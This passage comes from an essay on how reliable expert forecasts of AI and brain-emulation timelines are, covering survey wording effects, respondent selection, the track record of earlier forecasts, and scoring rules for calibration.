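years. Suppose nobody knows whether r will be 1 or 3. A project of 30 units then takes between 10 and 30 years, and a project of 150 units takes between 50 and 150. The width goes from 20 years to 100, while the ratio stays at three, because W cancels out. Forecasts from falling costs behave in the same way, since a slower rate of decline stretches every wait by the same factor.

If the only unknown were whether a one-off delay in funding would push the start back by 20 years, the range would be 20 years wide for every animal.

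The match with the survey is rough. Respondents rounded their dates, so the worm's true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 6. They also may not have been thinking about rates. People may just space their answers further apart for more distant events.

A factor of three is rather narrow for a technology that nobody has built even for a worm. When Müller and Bostrom asked respondents in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could do most human jobs, the median 90% date was about six times as far off as the median 10% date. Among AI researchers in 2023 who named years for machines that could do every task, the factor was ten (5 years and 50 years). Neuroscientists may have a clearer idea of what remains to be done, but overconfidence seems at least as likely to explain their narrow range.

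The neuroscientists' range of 2045 to 2095 also may not match any one respondent's range, because each end is a separate median. For example, three respondents might give these dates.

| Respondent | 10% year | 90% year | Width in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2035 | 2045 | 10 |
| B | 2045 | 2200 | 155 |
| C | 2075 | 2095 | 20 |
| Median of each column | 2045 | 2095 | 20 |

The median dates are the same as in the survey, 50 years apart. But none of the three respondents gave that range, and two of them are far more confident than it suggests.

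### The effect of wording

Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When they asked instead when it would be possible to build machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, the 50% year was 2116.

The dates for the two questions are 69 years apart, and the gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Yet the questions describe nearly the same event, because a job consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

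Grace and colleagues don't know the reason. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about jobs first answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and were then asked to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such an occupation will probably give a later date than someone who has been thinking about tasks in general.

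Even the form of the answer affects the forecast. Some researchers named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task, which implied a wait of 17 years. Others gave the probability of this happening within fixed numbers of years, which implied a wait of 34 years.

The neuroscientists answered in the format that produced the shorter predicted wait. If the other format would also have doubled their predicted wait for a mouse emulation, their median would have been about 2106 instead of 2065. The effect might be smaller or absent for neuroscientists, but nobody has tested this.

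Adamczewski concedes that a purist might not call this disagreement, since the same expert might give either answer depending on the question. In that case, the expert has no settled opinion.

People often leave out these details when they quote the results. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for human-level AI, and six of those gave only the earlier one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, mentions the 69-year gap but attaches Müller and Bostrom's definition to the 2047 date. That definition only requires a machine to do most professions as well as a typical human, which is much easier than what the 2023 survey asked about. Another survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker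 paid to do them. Anyone who compares dates across these surveys to see whether opinion has changed is partly comparing definitions.

### A panel from 2026

The most recent large panel still gave a wide range of dates for AGI after several years of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts collected in April and May. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all the work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

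These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it reaches 50% around 2057 if the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065. Quoting "2050" alone makes the experts sound more confident than they were.

The question was also unusual in asking for the chance that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which depends on opinion as well as technology. On an earlier question of this type, the average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress most resembled a "rapid" scenario. According to a comment in the forum discussion *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report first presented this figure as the probability of that scenario and later corrected it. The two are different because an expert could be certain that progress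 will be slow and still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid.

### The effect of who answers

Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. Among attendees of conferences on general AI, 46% chose whole-brain emulation. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 29 replied and none chose it. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because if even one in ten top-cited researchers favoured emulation, a sample of 29 would include no supporters only about 5% of the time.

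The general-AI group also had the highest response rate, making up 20% of those invited but 42% of the 170 replies. This pulled the pooled median year for human-level AI down to 2040, which was the group's own median. The other three groups' medians were 2048 or 2050. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticises the survey on these grounds and notes that only the 29 most-cited researchers were leading experts.

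Still, the groups differed much less about when human-level AI would arrive than about brain emulation as a way to reach it. A person's date for human-level AI is therefore a poor guide to what they think of emulation. Only three of the 170 replies came from biologists or neuroscientists.

People who refuse to answer are a harder problem. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To check whether non-respondents had skewed the results, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them to take part, but only three did. The two from the most-cited group gave earlier dates than that group's median. This doesn't fit the idea that sceptics were staying silent, but three people are too few to settle the question.

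Selection can also affect forecasts in less obvious ways. In all three AI researcher surveys that Grace and colleagues compared, people with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to do every task significantly sooner than people with degrees from North America did. A survey at a conference in Singapore might therefore produce a different median from one in Boston, even with the same questions.

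### How earlier forecasts turned out

The best record for checking expert forecasts comes from AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which 352 of them estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared their answers with what had happened by 2023. By his count, the median forecast had been too early about as often as too late. Only one milestone, beating the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*, fell outside the respondents' 90% range, because AI still hadn't reached it. They had predicted the history essay for 2023, the year Alexander counts it as achieved.

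The same questions produced much worse forecasts in 2022. Nine milestones had been reached by 2023, all earlier than the median forecast, and respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. If the forecasts were well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever arrive that early. Five of the nine arrived with ChatGPT, about three months after the survey closed, though respondents had expected them to take four to ten years. Others had been reached before the survey. A program beat professional poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for that milestone in 2022 was 2027.

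These misses aren't independent, since one product accounts for more than half of them. But the respondents were also bad at judging which milestones were easiest. Their predicted order had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a distance that sounded right, such as five years for a moderately hard problem, and would have chosen the same distance in any year. If so, the good results of 2016 were partly luck. The surveys give this some support. In the six years between them, the predicted date of the median milestone moved three years later, when it would have moved six years if respondents had kept to fixed distances and not at all if they had kept to fixed dates.

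Müller and Bostrom warn that predictions about AI are often inaccurate, citing a study of famous predictions by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. They add that forecasts of human-level AI tend to place it about 25 years away, no matter when they are made. Émile Torres, quoted in Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, cites 2012 research that found experts' long-term AI predictions were no more accurate than the public's.

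The rule about 25 years has exceptions. In a poll of 67 computer scientists that Donald Michie described in 1973, the most common answer for human-level computing was more than 50 years. On the question about machines doing every task, the expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Respondents seem to have reacted to news, though rather late, because the wait wouldn't have fallen by nearly half if they had always chosen a comfortable distance. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which presents the 2024 survey, describes their view as "sooner than we thought".

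More recent forecasts have erred in the same direction. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI on tasks and rates their length by how long they take a human. The best model at the time could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success, and the median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, which was already more than four-fifths of the expected increase.

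Practised forecasters do somewhat better, though AI seems hard for them too. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. The platform's forecasts beat a simple formula, which extrapolates from how often something has happened before, by an average of 1.25 points across all questions but only 0.88 points on the 56 about AI.

None of this record concerns brain emulation, and the AI researchers' recent errors don't mean that neuroscientists' dates are also too late, because emulation depends on slow laboratory work as well as software. Neuroscientists have answered the question about mice only once, so nobody can tell whether they believe in 2065 specifically or just mean "about forty years". If a repeat survey in 2034 gave a median of 2075, with no major setback in between, the second explanation would look more likely.

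### What a wide range is worth

A range like 2045 to 2095 will prove wrong if a mouse emulation arrives in 2035, despite the common complaint that almost any outcome fits such a range. Someone who holds this range should also bet against an emulation by 2045 at even odds, and should think Eon Systems' target of 2028 very unlikely to be met.

The complaint is stronger when a forecaster widens ranges only to be safe. Calibration alone can't prevent this. A forecaster could give 80% intervals that run from tomorrow to the year 5000 for four questions and cover a single afternoon for the fifth. These intervals would be calibrated, since about four in five would contain the answer, but none would be useful.

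Scoring rules reward forecasters for being informative as well as calibrated. One common rule gives a penalty of

−log₂(p),

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Certainty in the right answer costs nothing, 50% costs 1 point, and 1% costs 6.6.

Suppose three people forecast whether each of 100 technologies will exist by 2040, and 50 of the technologies do. Iris gives every technology a 50% chance. Tom gives half of them an 80% chance and the other half a 20% chance. Forty of the technologies he rated at 80% exist by 2040, as do ten of those he rated at 20%. Max splits the technologies into the same halves as Tom but gives them chances of 99% and 1%.

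| Forecaster | Probabilities | Calibrated | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 50% for everything | Yes | 1.00 |
| Tom | 80% or 20% | Yes | 0.72 |
| Max | 99% or 1% | No | 1.34 |

Tom gave the actual outcome a probability of 80% in 80 cases and 20% in the other 20, so his average penalty is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 0.72. He does better than Iris because he can tell likely technologies from unlikely ones. Max can tell them apart just as well, but he was nearly certain the 20 times he was wrong, so he does worse than Iris, who knows nothing about the technologies.

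The choice of rule affects the ranking. If the penalty were the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, Max would win with a penalty of 0.20 to Iris's 0.25. Squared error gives only a light penalty for being almost certain and wrong. Adamczewski's related reason for preferring the logarithmic rule is that going from 95% to nearly 100% is a far bigger change of belief than going from 50% to 55%.

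Forecasters of a mouse emulation are more like Iris than Tom, but their wide ranges may still be the best available. If the evidence doesn't strongly favour one decade over the next, giving a narrower range would make them like Max.

### When a range is too wide to act on

Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision it is used for. Suppose a charity could spend $1 million now on rules for the treatment of emulated animals, and this would save it $15 million if a mouse emulation arrived by 2045. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of an emulation by then is above 1 in 15, or about 7%. The typical neuroscientist gives 10%, so the charity should go ahead, and it doesn't need to know whether the emulation is more likely in 2065 or 2085.

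The same forecast is nearly useless to someone who needs the right decade. The neuroscientists' median estimates give a mouse emulation a 40% chance of arriving between 2045 and 2065 and another 40% chance of arriving between 2065 and 2095. If the probability is spread evenly within each period, the chance that it arrives between 2060 and 2070, the ten years around the 2065 median, is only about 17%.

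Disagreement is a different problem, because the decision may depend on which experts one believes. The AI researchers gave full automation by 2048 chances ranging from under 1% to over 60%. If a precaution is worth taking at any chance above 0.5%, at least half of them would support it, since the middle half gave 1% or more. If it is worth taking only above 20%, they would be evenly split. A planner in that position would learn more by asking a few people on each side for their reasons than by surveying another thousand.

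Waiting is often the best response to a wide range if delay does little harm and some warning is likely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that particular AI abilities can appear suddenly, which is a reason not to count on warning in AI. Models became much better at adding large numbers, for example, once people prompted them to work step by step. A mouse emulation is less likely to come as a surprise, because someone would first have to map a mouse brain, which takes years and is hard to miss. A worm emulation should provide an earlier check. The median neuroscientist was 90% confident of one by 2055, so if none exists by then, the dates for the mouse should move later too.
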